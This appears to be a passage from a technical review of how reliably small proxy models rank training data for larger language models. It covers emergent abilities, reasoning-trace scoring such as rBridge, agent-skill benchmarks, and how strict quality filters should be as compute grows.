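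Yuan and colleagues attribute this collapse to the reversal. That is plausible but not certain, because ByDoRe's own search covered only 0.4 billion tokens and ended before the two losses crossed, so it can't have detected the reversal either. A mixture of code and one company's emails is also unusual training data. The result is better evidence that small, heavily repeated sources can make short runs misleading than that rankings of ordinary mixtures are unstable. In the *Olmix* experiments, for instance, 30-million-parameter models ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did.

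Wang and colleagues varied the length of their proxy runs from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter and still found correlations above 0.85 at low learning rates. But none of their runs repeated any text, and they list repeated data as an open problem. This matters in practice because recipes such as Olmo 3's repeat the best documents several times.

### Ranking subsets for fine-tuning

Nearly all of this evidence is about pretraining. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one small check for supervised fine-tuning. They searched for good sequences of filters to apply to a pool of 90,000 instructions, judging each sequence by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on the subset it produced. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on seven of those subsets. The scores are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

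| Subset | Score at 1.5B | Rank at 1.5B | Score at 7B | Rank at 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

The rank correlation is 0.82, and the two models give the same order for 17 of the 21 pairs, a decision accuracy of 81%. Much of this agreement comes from subsets 6 and 7, which were clearly bad for both models. Among the other five subsets, the rank correlation is 0.6 and the models give the same order for seven of the ten pairs.

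The swap of subsets 1 and 2 is not meaningful, because scores for a single recipe varied by about half a point between random seeds. Subset 3 is a more serious miss, because it scored almost 6 points below the best subset at 1.5 billion parameters, far more than noise of that size would explain, but level with it at 7 billion. Wu and colleagues describe transfer between the two sizes as approximate and recommend checking on the larger model. Choosing the subset that scored best at 1.5 billion would have lost only 0.02 points here, so the small runs still identified one of the best subsets.

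## Predicting reasoning ability that small models do not show

A developer can rank data sets by small models' accuracy only if the data affect that accuracy. On a hard reasoning test, a small model gets almost nothing right whatever it trains on. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from models of several sizes trained on the same data. As training went on, the larger models' accuracy on MATH500 rose steadily, but the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was noisy, and a line fitted to it sloped downwards. A developer relying on the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that more training makes models worse at mathematics.

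Some developers use larger proxy models to predict reasoning ability, with up to 15 billion parameters, but this loses much of the saving from using a small model. According to Koh and colleagues, a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens can cost more than $50,000. The alternative is to find a score that reflects differences in the training data before accuracy does.

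### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The model then solves the problem with probability *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem | Expected number solved out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 3 |
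| 0.7 | 2.8% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 54 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 174 |

The first column rises evenly, but accuracy stays near zero for half of the table and then shoots up.

This makes it hard to compare data sets. Say a small model gets each step right 50% of the time after training on data set A and 55% of the time after training on B. On 500 such problems, it would solve an average of 0.5 with A and 1.3 with B. B would score higher in only about 56% of comparisons, while 30% would be ties and A would score higher in the rest. If the developer could mark all 5,000 steps separately, the model would get about 2,500 right with A and 2,750 with B, a gap of five standard errors.

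Real solutions are more complicated than this, because a model can detect its own mistakes and many problems can be solved in more than one way.

### Whether the jumps are real

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. Writing out the reasoning before the answer did not help until models reached about 100 billion parameters. These sizes are out of date, since far smaller models now solve much harder problems, but whether a larger model's abilities can be predicted from smaller ones is still a question for today's small models and harder tests.

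In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jumps come from how performance is measured. They explained the jumps with the calculation above, using tokens in place of steps. On multiplication and addition problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models seemed to jump with size, but when the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

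Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved while their accuracy stayed close to random. They thought the explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also appear on tests where the model only has to choose an option.

Later work suggests that the choice of measure accounts for some jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same data. On MMLU and GSM8K, models of every size did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU, the probability the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, had the same threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists other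 tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

Chance also affects when a model acquires a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained them all on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. After training, one group of copies scored close to 0% on MMLU because they didn't answer in the required format, and another scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies' losses also fell into two groups, so the split wasn't just caused by measuring accuracy. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all learned the format from the same data. Part of the MMLU threshold may therefore come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which has little to do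 with the subject being tested.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces each jump in the abilities of small Pythia models to their attention, which determines the earlier tokens a model draws on. On one task, finishing a sequence that the model had just seen, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two checkpoints. Ten models of the same size made the jump at different times, and some of the smallest models never did. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of a few parts of the network from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, most of the improvement appeared immediately.

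These tasks are far simpler than competition mathematics, but they show that a better measure can't always reveal a skill early. A finer score will detect a gain that accuracy hides, but only if the small model has already made that gain. If the model hasn't learned the skill at all, a comparison based on one run per data set may be decided by the random seed. A loss averaged over many problems can still fall smoothly, because the model learns different skills at different times. Khaddaj and colleagues' proxies, for instance, had informative average losses on tests where their accuracy was no better than guessing.

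### Scoring a small model on a stronger model's reasoning

Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, measures how well a small model predicts a good solution, so the model doesn't have to produce one. It has four steps:

1. A frontier model (one of the most capable available, here GPT-4o) solves each test question, writing out its reasoning.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning, drop the final answer, and record how confident the frontier model was in each token it wrote.
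3. The small model reads the question and the reasoning, and the researchers compute its loss on every token.
4. They average these losses, giving more weight to tokens in which the frontier model was confident.

For a reasoning trace of *N* tokens *y* written in answer to a question *x*, the score is

score = (1/*N*) × sum over *i* of *w*_i × (-log p(*y*_i | *x*, earlier tokens of *y*))

where p is the small model's probability. Lower scores are better. The weight comes from the frontier model's confidence *c*_i:

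*w*_i = (*c*_i - min *c*) / (max *c* - min *c*)

This rescales the weights so that the least certain token in the trace gets 0 and the most certain gets 1. The two models may split words into different tokens, so the method gives each letter the probability of the frontier model's token that contains it, then averages over the letters in the small model's token. If GPT-4o wrote "remain" with probability 0.9 and "der" with probability 1, and the small model treats "remainder" as one token, then *c* is (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 1)/9, or about 0.93.

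Koh and colleagues reason that a frontier model is confident about the steps a solution depends on and less confident about wording and layout. The table shows three tokens from an imaginary trace and a small model's losses on them after training on two data sets.

| Token | GPT-4o's confidence | Weight | Loss, data set 1 | Loss, data set 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "First" | 0.40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
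| "modulo" | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "so" | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average | | | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| rBridge score | | | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The plain average doesn't distinguish between the data sets, but rBridge ranks the first higher because it improved the model's prediction of the mathematical term. However, a frontier model's confidence is an imperfect guide to a token's importance. The frontier model also assigns very high confidence to trivial tokens, such as the second half of a word, and it may assign low confidence at the point where it chooses between two methods.

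### Ranking 25 data sets

Koh and colleagues tested rBridge on the 25 data recipes from DataDecide, using proxies with 3.7 million to 98 million parameters and targets with 1.2 billion. rBridge reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%. The best of five other scores, which included accuracy and the probability of the right answer, needed at least 100 times more compute to match that. For the smallest proxies, which had trained on only 87 million tokens, ranking the recipes by accuracy was no better than chance.

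This is a large saving, but the only tests were ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Koh and colleagues left out MATH500 and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, because results on them are too noisy at this scale. The experiment therefore shows that rBridge can rank data for fairly easy questions with very small models, but not that the same ranking would hold for difficult mathematics.

Koh and colleagues suggest using such a ranking only to discard the worst candidates. A developer would then train 1-billion-parameter proxies on the remaining data sets and use rBridge on the harder tests. They argue that data good for hard reasoning must also be good for easier questions. That is plausible when discarding bad web text, but it could fail for specialised data. A collection of formal proofs, for example, might help a lot with mathematics but little with common sense.

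### Predicting larger models on the same data

A second experiment includes the harder tests and uses models of 1, 13 and 32 billion parameters, but only one data set. Koh and colleagues scored each model at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and fitted curves that predict the larger model's accuracy from the small model's score. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy that the curve explains, with a column for each of four ways of scoring the 1-billion-parameter model.

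| Test | Accuracy | Loss on the test's own answers | Loss on GPT-4o's reasoning | rBridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
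| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, rBridge's average is 0.83. On data points held out of the fit, its predictions were off by about 1.4 percentage points at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 at 32 billion.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from using a written-out solution rather than from the weights. Without the weights, the average falls only from 0.874 to 0.867 at 13 billion parameters and from 0.826 to 0.820 at 32 billion. The largest gains are on the three multiple-choice tests, whose own answers contain no reasoning. The loss on the test's own answers was already a fairly good predictor for GSM8K and MATH500, which come with worked solutions, and for HumanEval, which comes with working programs. A developer who has such solutions may not need a frontier model.

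The high R² values provide little evidence that the small model can help choose data, because the experiment varied only the length of training. Both models improve as training continues, so any quantity that changes steadily over a run will track the larger model's accuracy. The number of training tokens might predict it just as well without a small model, but Koh and colleagues didn't include that comparison. The experiment does show that loss on a reasoning trace is much less noisy than accuracy, and a useful proxy score needs low noise.

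### Carrying the prediction to another data set

A third experiment is closer to the problem a developer faces. Koh and colleagues again fitted curves on the first data set, this time from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on one other data set and used the same curves to predict how well a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that data set would do. Models of both sizes were trained on a trillion tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent at 7 billion parameters.

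| Test | First data set, actual | Second data set, actual | Second data set, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 10.2 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 54.3 |

The predictions put the two data sets in the right order on all five tests, and four of the predictions were within 1.5 points. But even the 7-billion-parameter models could barely do the two hardest tests. The difference on MATH500 is four problems out of 500, and guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. The experiment compared only one pair of data sets, and always predicting that the first was better would have been right on four of the five tests. The prediction for GSM8K was almost exact, which is encouraging, but the experiment is too small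 to settle much else.

### How much of the judgement is the small model's own

rBridge uses a much stronger model to determine what good reasoning looks like and which parts of it matter, so even if the method works, that doesn't show that a small model's judgement alone is enough. Generating the stronger model's reasoning traces cost less than $10 per test. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of GPT-4o gave similar results.

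Koh and colleagues kept traces that led to wrong answers, and filtering them out made little difference in early experiments. This suggests the score partly measures how familiar the small model is with the subject and the style of the reasoning. If so, a data set full of text written by a similar frontier model would score well even if a model learned little from it. Dang and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because their 3-billion-parameter student came to write more like its teacher while solving fewer problems than a copy with different training.

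Scoring a fixed trace also can't measure whether the small model would recover from its own mistakes, because the earlier steps it reads always look correct. Today's reasoning models often check their work and backtrack, and Koh and colleagues haven't tested rBridge on the long traces these models produce.

### Other scores for mathematics and code

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain why some scores work better than others on the DataDecide models. They define a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run, with both divided by the average score. Across tests, the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, but neither quantity alone predicted decision accuracy well.

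Replacing accuracy with the loss on correct answers raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the tests. But Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy with the same measure for small and large models, so the improvement may show only that small models' losses predict large models' losses. When Magnusson and colleagues predicted accuracy instead, a continuous score didn't help on mathematics, perhaps because the 1-billion-parameter models they used as targets were too weak at it to rank meaningfully.

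Developers already use this kind of score. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) evaluates models by their loss, in bits per byte, on reference solutions to GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP. Dividing by the length in bytes makes the loss comparable between models that split text into different tokens.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested rBridge on a different problem, ranking 18 finished reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The tests included competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. rBridge's rankings had an average correlation (rho) of only 0.33 with the models' actual results, about the same as the 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. Data selection is an easier task for a proxy, because it compares models of the same design and size. Still, the result shows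 that a model's loss on good reasoning isn't a general measure of its reasoning ability.

Patel and colleagues' alternative also has models read solutions written by stronger ones, but it computes 80 scores from their predictions. One is the share of tokens in the solution that were among the model's five most likely choices. A ranking formula then learns how to combine the scores, using models and tests with known results. On tests it had not learned from, its rankings reached an average rho of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single score. The main comparison omits the obvious baseline of ranking the models by their known results on the other tests.

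Patel and colleagues used DataDecide to test scores for choosing pretraining data. The best was the top-five share with extra weight on common tokens, which reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 0.001% of the target's compute. Ranking the data by the proxies' test results took roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy. Because they picked this score from many tried on the same 25 recipes, it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

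The best single score for the reasoning models gave extra weight to rare tokens instead, perhaps because common words are enough to show whether a small model has learned to follow ordinary explanations, while strong models differ mostly on the unusual steps. The data-selection result comes from ten multiple-choice tests that require little reasoning. Patel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the method can choose pretraining data for reasoning, and they know of no collection of models comparable to DataDecide for testing this.

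### Agent tasks

An agent works through a long task by taking actions and reacting to the results, for example by editing a program and running its tests. A model that has only had pretraining usually can't follow the instructions well enough to start, so its score on such tasks can't be used to judge its training data. Ordinary tests such as MMLU are a poor substitute. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88. After instruction training, their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, differed by 30 points.

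APTBench turns records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer. Given the first several steps of a bug fix, the model must choose the best plan for the next step or write the next command. In other questions, it must find the faulty lines of code or pick out the statements in a report that a web page supports. For many of these questions, language models create the wrong options by introducing errors into the right one, for instance by removing a step or changing the order. Qin and colleagues report that scores on these questions correlate closely with the models' later performance as agents. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose developers used APTBench to evaluate its agent skills before any further training.

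This evidence is about comparing base models, whereas a developer choosing data would need to know whether the ranking of small models trained on different data sets holds at full size. Many of the bug-fixing questions are between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens long, which is too long for a proxy trained only on short passages to process. Each question also supplies a successful history up to that point, so a model can choose the right next step every time without having to deal with the consequences of a wrong one.

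## How strict a quality filter should be as models grow

Two models can give documents the same quality ranking and still need different cut-offs for how many to keep, as happened with problems ranked by pass rate and with preference data ranked by difficulty. Developers often choose the cut-off by training small models on strictly and loosely filtered text and comparing the results. Several studies suggest that a cut-off chosen this way will be too strict for a much larger model.

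### What a quality classifier selects

The usual filter is a classifier. The developer collects a small set of trusted documents, trains the classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, study this method, which they call classifier-based quality filtering. An ideal classifier gives a document *x* the score

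s(*x*) = p_trusted(*x*) / (p_trusted(*x*) + p_web(*x*))

where the two probabilities measure how common such a document is in the trusted set and on the web. A page therefore scores well for being rare on the web as well as for resembling the trusted documents.

In one experiment, models with 350 million parameters were trained on text filtered at various cut-offs, using five sets of trusted documents. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test, generally rose as the filter got stricter. But for four of the five sets, the models' loss on the trusted documents fell at first and then rose. With two of them, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter at all. The filter that gives the lowest loss therefore tends to be looser than the one that gives the highest test accuracy.

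### Whether quality belongs to the text alone

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a definition of quality under which text A is better than text B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on the same amount of B. This could never happen if training were perfect, because nothing would beat training on the same kind of text as the test. Whether A is better can therefore depend on the model and on how long it trains.

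One experiment compared training sets containing different numbers of documents whose tokens had been randomly shuffled. Models trained on sets with fewer shuffled documents generally made better predictions, even on sets with more of them. Fitted curves showed much the same pattern at every model size from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, although the effect narrowed with more training text. In this sense, text that is better for training small models is mostly also better for training large ones.

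The classifier's scores failed the same test. Models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of documents better than models trained on that 5%, possibly because the middling documents were more varied. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using such filters to remove bad text rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

### The best cut-off at different training budgets

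In the Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) measured how the best cut-off changes with compute. Their filter, BETR, favours web pages that resemble the training questions of chosen tests. They ranked a sample of 10 million pages by similarity to each question and scored each page by its best rank across all the questions. They then trained a small classifier to predict which pages score highest, and used it to sort the whole pool.

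They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, a pool of web text that also includes machine-written paraphrases. For each amount of compute, they used the balance of model size and training length that gave the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve to the best percentage to keep:

percentage kept = 4 × 10^-5 × *C*^0.25

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training.

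| Training operations | Best of the four rates | Fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^20 | 3% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 10% | 13% |
| 10^23 | 30% | 22% |

The study's summary reports a tenfold rise, from 3% to 30%, but both are among the only four rates tested, each about three times the one before. An exponent of 0.25 gives only a 5.6-fold rise over the same range of compute. The largest run used for the fits took 6 × 10^21 operations, so both figures for 10^23 operations are extrapolations.

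On a second pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the exponent was 0.14, and the curve rises from about 4% at 10^20 operations to 10% at 10^23. If both curves held indefinitely, filtering would stop being useful at about 4 × 10^25 operations on Nemotron-CC and about 10^30 on DCLM-RefinedWeb. These predictions are too far apart to be of much practical use, and Mizrahi and colleagues note that another type of curve may fit better as the percentage approaches 100.

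Model size seems to matter more than training length. Training a 6.6-billion-parameter model for longer still raised the best rate from 3% to 10%, but the rate didn't reach 30% below 10^24 operations. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisier and more varied text, which fits with larger students gaining more from unlikely solutions.

The study also includes direct measurements at 7 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on the ten tests the filter targeted.

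| Pool | Training tokens | No filter | Top 10% | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 140 billion | 56.0 | 62.3 | 6.3 |
| | 1.4 trillion | 63.3 | 66.5 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 140 billion | 59.5 | 64.6 | 5.1 |
| | 1.4 trillion | 64.9 | 67.5 | 2.6 |

Training for ten times as long halved the benefit of filtering, but at 6 × 10^22 operations it was still well above the noise. Much of the benefit was specific to these tests. On 39 other tests, the longer-trained models gained nothing from the filter on DCLM-RefinedWeb but gained 3.5 points on Nemotron-CC.

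Nait Saada and colleagues dispute the trend. In their experiments, they found no clear relation between compute and the best cut-off once they allowed for noise, and they think extrapolation explains the Apple result. That is a fair objection to the figure of 30%, but the change from 3% to 10% lies mostly within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues measured. The largest model that Nait Saada and colleagues list took just under 10^21 operations to train, which is about where that change begins, so they may not have used enough compute to see it.

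### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which training set is best when compute is not a constraint. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
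| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages left after removing duplicates and applying a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes, from 15 million parameters upward, on the unfiltered pool and on each filtered version. They varied the length of training up to about 100 billion tokens, or 150 passes through the pool. They also tuned weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that limits the harm from repeating data.

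After 100 billion tokens, a 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool still did worse than models of that size trained on data from the four looser filters, and it showed no sign of catching up. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Of the six training sets, the unfiltered pool was the worst for a developer with little compute and the best for one with the most.

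The loss is an average over three collections of fairly clean text: filtered web pages, educational pages and machine-written articles. So the large models predicted clean text better when their training data also included the text a filter would remove. Results on three easy question-answering tests showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier. Since loss can favour looser filters than test accuracy does, the case for dropping the filter is weaker for a developer who cares mainly about test scores.

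DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the pool is only 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens filtered the same way. The unfiltered pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### Shuffled words and random strings

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the pool: strings of made-up words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and additional web pages with their words shuffled. At the most extreme setting, the shuffled pages were eight times the size of the pool, so only about a tenth of the training text was intact.

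Any amount of either kind of junk harmed the 15-million-parameter model. The harm shrank as models grew, and at 330 million parameters most of the shuffled sets gave a lower loss than the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens of training. The exception was the set with eight times as much shuffled text, which still had a higher loss than the pool alone after 100 billion tokens, though its loss was falling.

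A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model that reads "France" and "Paris" in the same jumbled sentence can learn that they are connected. The random strings contain no such information, and larger models mostly learned to ignore them.

This is consistent with the finding that shuffled documents make worse training data at every size. In that experiment, shuffled documents replaced intact ones in a fixed amount of training, whereas here they were extra, and the model had already trained on the intact ones many times. Shuffled text can therefore be worse than intact text for both small and large models, while only the large model benefits from adding it.

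The shuffled pages didn't help the model predict the first word of a document, because there is no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this one drawback to disappear in larger models, but it affects only the first few words.

### Why capacity might matter

Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model that can learn at most *r* separate patterns. The data come from several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. They prove that the lowest possible error is

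error = (sum of σ_j² for all *j* greater than *r*) + noise

where the σ values, sorted from largest to smallest, measure how much each pattern contributes to the data. A model with enough capacity learns them all and is left only with the noise. A smaller one has to leave out the patterns that contribute least.

Suppose the data is 20% useful text and 80% junk, each follows one pattern, and the two patterns are equally strong. The squared σ values are then 0.2 for useful text and 0.8 for junk. A model with *r* = 1 does best by learning the junk pattern, so it predicts useful text no better than before training. If a filter removes the junk, the same model learns the useful pattern. A model with *r* = 2 learns both patterns, so the filter doesn't change how well it predicts useful text.

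This theory explains why junk harms small models, but not why the unfiltered pool was better for large ones, because in the theory extra capacity only makes junk harmless. The benefit presumably comes from useful information in the discarded pages, which matters more once a model has learned most of what is in the pages that pass the filter.

False text that looks like good text is a different problem. A model of any size that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues analyse this with a model that answers by a vote among similar training examples. A filter helps such a model only if it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones.

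Suppose 800 pages answer a question correctly and 200 answer it wrongly. A filter that keeps half of the correct pages and a tenth of the wrong ones leaves 400 correct pages and 20 wrong ones, which raises the correct share from 80% to 95%. A very strict filter that happens to keep 1% of the correct pages and 2% of the wrong ones leaves 8 correct pages and 4 wrong ones, which lowers the correct share to 67%.

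To find out how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 refuted it. In all four subjects, supporting pages were more than ten times as common. This result is reassuring but limited, since they chose subjects with rare keywords and didn't look specifically at topics that attract misinformation. Their copy of the web also dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

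### The estimate for the whole web

A pool of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, using only RefinedWeb as the filtered alternative. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook the filtered one after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model eventually did better without the filter on the smallest pool, but not on the largest. The model size at which unfiltered text works better therefore grows with the amount of text.

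They extrapolated from these crossing points to a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, first assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and then assuming four passes through the data. Both estimates of the crossing point were near 10^30 operations. They cite estimates that the largest training runs so far took about 5 × 10^26 operations and that runs could reach 10^29 by 2030.

The two estimates agree on about 10^30 operations but imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on the whole pool about 42 times. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool tested, and beating RefinedWeb is easier than beating the best current filters. The 10^30 figure is good evidence that filtering will remain useful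 for years, but it doesn't reliably show when filtering will stop helping.

Mohri and colleagues say filtering still matters whenever compute is limited. Their experiments also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and all training after pretraining.

### When good text runs out

The best cut-off also loosens because a strict filter leaves fewer examples, so longer training repeats each one more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found this earlier in models that match images with captions. They started from 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the 10% whose captions best fitted the images. When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on the unfiltered pool gave better accuracy.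 By then the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and had little left to learn from it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, describe the same trade-off for language models with a formula. They sort web text into bands by quality. If a band contains *U* different tokens, each carrying *f* units of information, a model that reads it *R* times gains

information = *f* × *U* × log *K* × (1 - exp(-λ*R* / log *K*))

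where *K* is the total number of training tokens and λ measures how quickly the model absorbs text, which is higher for larger models. In their fit, *f* drops to 40% of its value from each band to the next. Rereading the best band is therefore worth less than reading fresh text from the next one once exp(-λ*R* / log *K*) falls below 0.4. If λ / log *K* is 0.1, this happens after about nine passes. If a larger model has a value of 0.2, it happens after about five.

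Liu and colleagues used the fitted formula to find the best mixture for a pool of 500 billion tokens. The table gives the share of training that should come from the top 5% of the pool.

| Model | 300 billion training tokens | 1 trillion training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 billion parameters | 76% | 50% |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 62% | 49% |
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 40% |

These are predictions, and the researchers trained a model on the recommended mixture only at 2.5 billion parameters, where it beat the other mixtures they tried.

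*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for strict filters. DCLM-Baseline contains roughly the best tenth of RefinedWeb, as ranked by a quality classifier. Ten passes through it gave better test results than one pass through a RefinedWeb set ten times larger, for models with up to 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens. This required a higher weight decay than the default. Doubling it raised the average score for ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523.

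That largest run took about 2 × 10^22 operations, so the result doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, who trained far longer relative to the size of their pool. Fang and colleagues expect filters to become looser as budgets grow. They also show that a developer needn't choose a single cut-off. When good text was scarce, repeating the best documents up to five times and weaker ones less often worked slightly better than repeating only the best, averaging 41.2 against 40.4.

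### Which way a small proxy errs

Most of these studies suggest that a small model trained briefly does best with a strict filter, because it has little capacity to spare for low-quality text and doesn't train long enough to run out of good text. Choosing the cut-off with a small proxy therefore tends to discard text that a larger target model could use. On the Apple study's curve for Nemotron-CC, the best filter would keep 4% of the text for a proxy trained with 10^20 operations and 22% for a target trained with 10^23.

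Running more small experiments of the same size won't correct this, because they only give a more precise estimate of the best cut-off for the proxy, not for the larger model. Magnusson and colleagues found a decision accuracy of about 80% for small runs, but that figure doesn't show whether the mistakes lean towards strict filters.

Small runs can still help if they cover a range of sizes. Liu and colleagues fitted their formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. A standard scaling curve fitted to the same range underestimated the loss of larger models. Even an error as small as 0.15% can matter, because different mixtures can give very similar losses. Across 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76,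 which is enough to avoid bad mixtures but not to find the best one.

The small runs also need to repeat text as often as the large run will. A small run that trains on a few billion tokens from a pool of trillions uses each document at most once, so its results can't show that the large run will use up the best documents. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking the pool in proportion to the training run.

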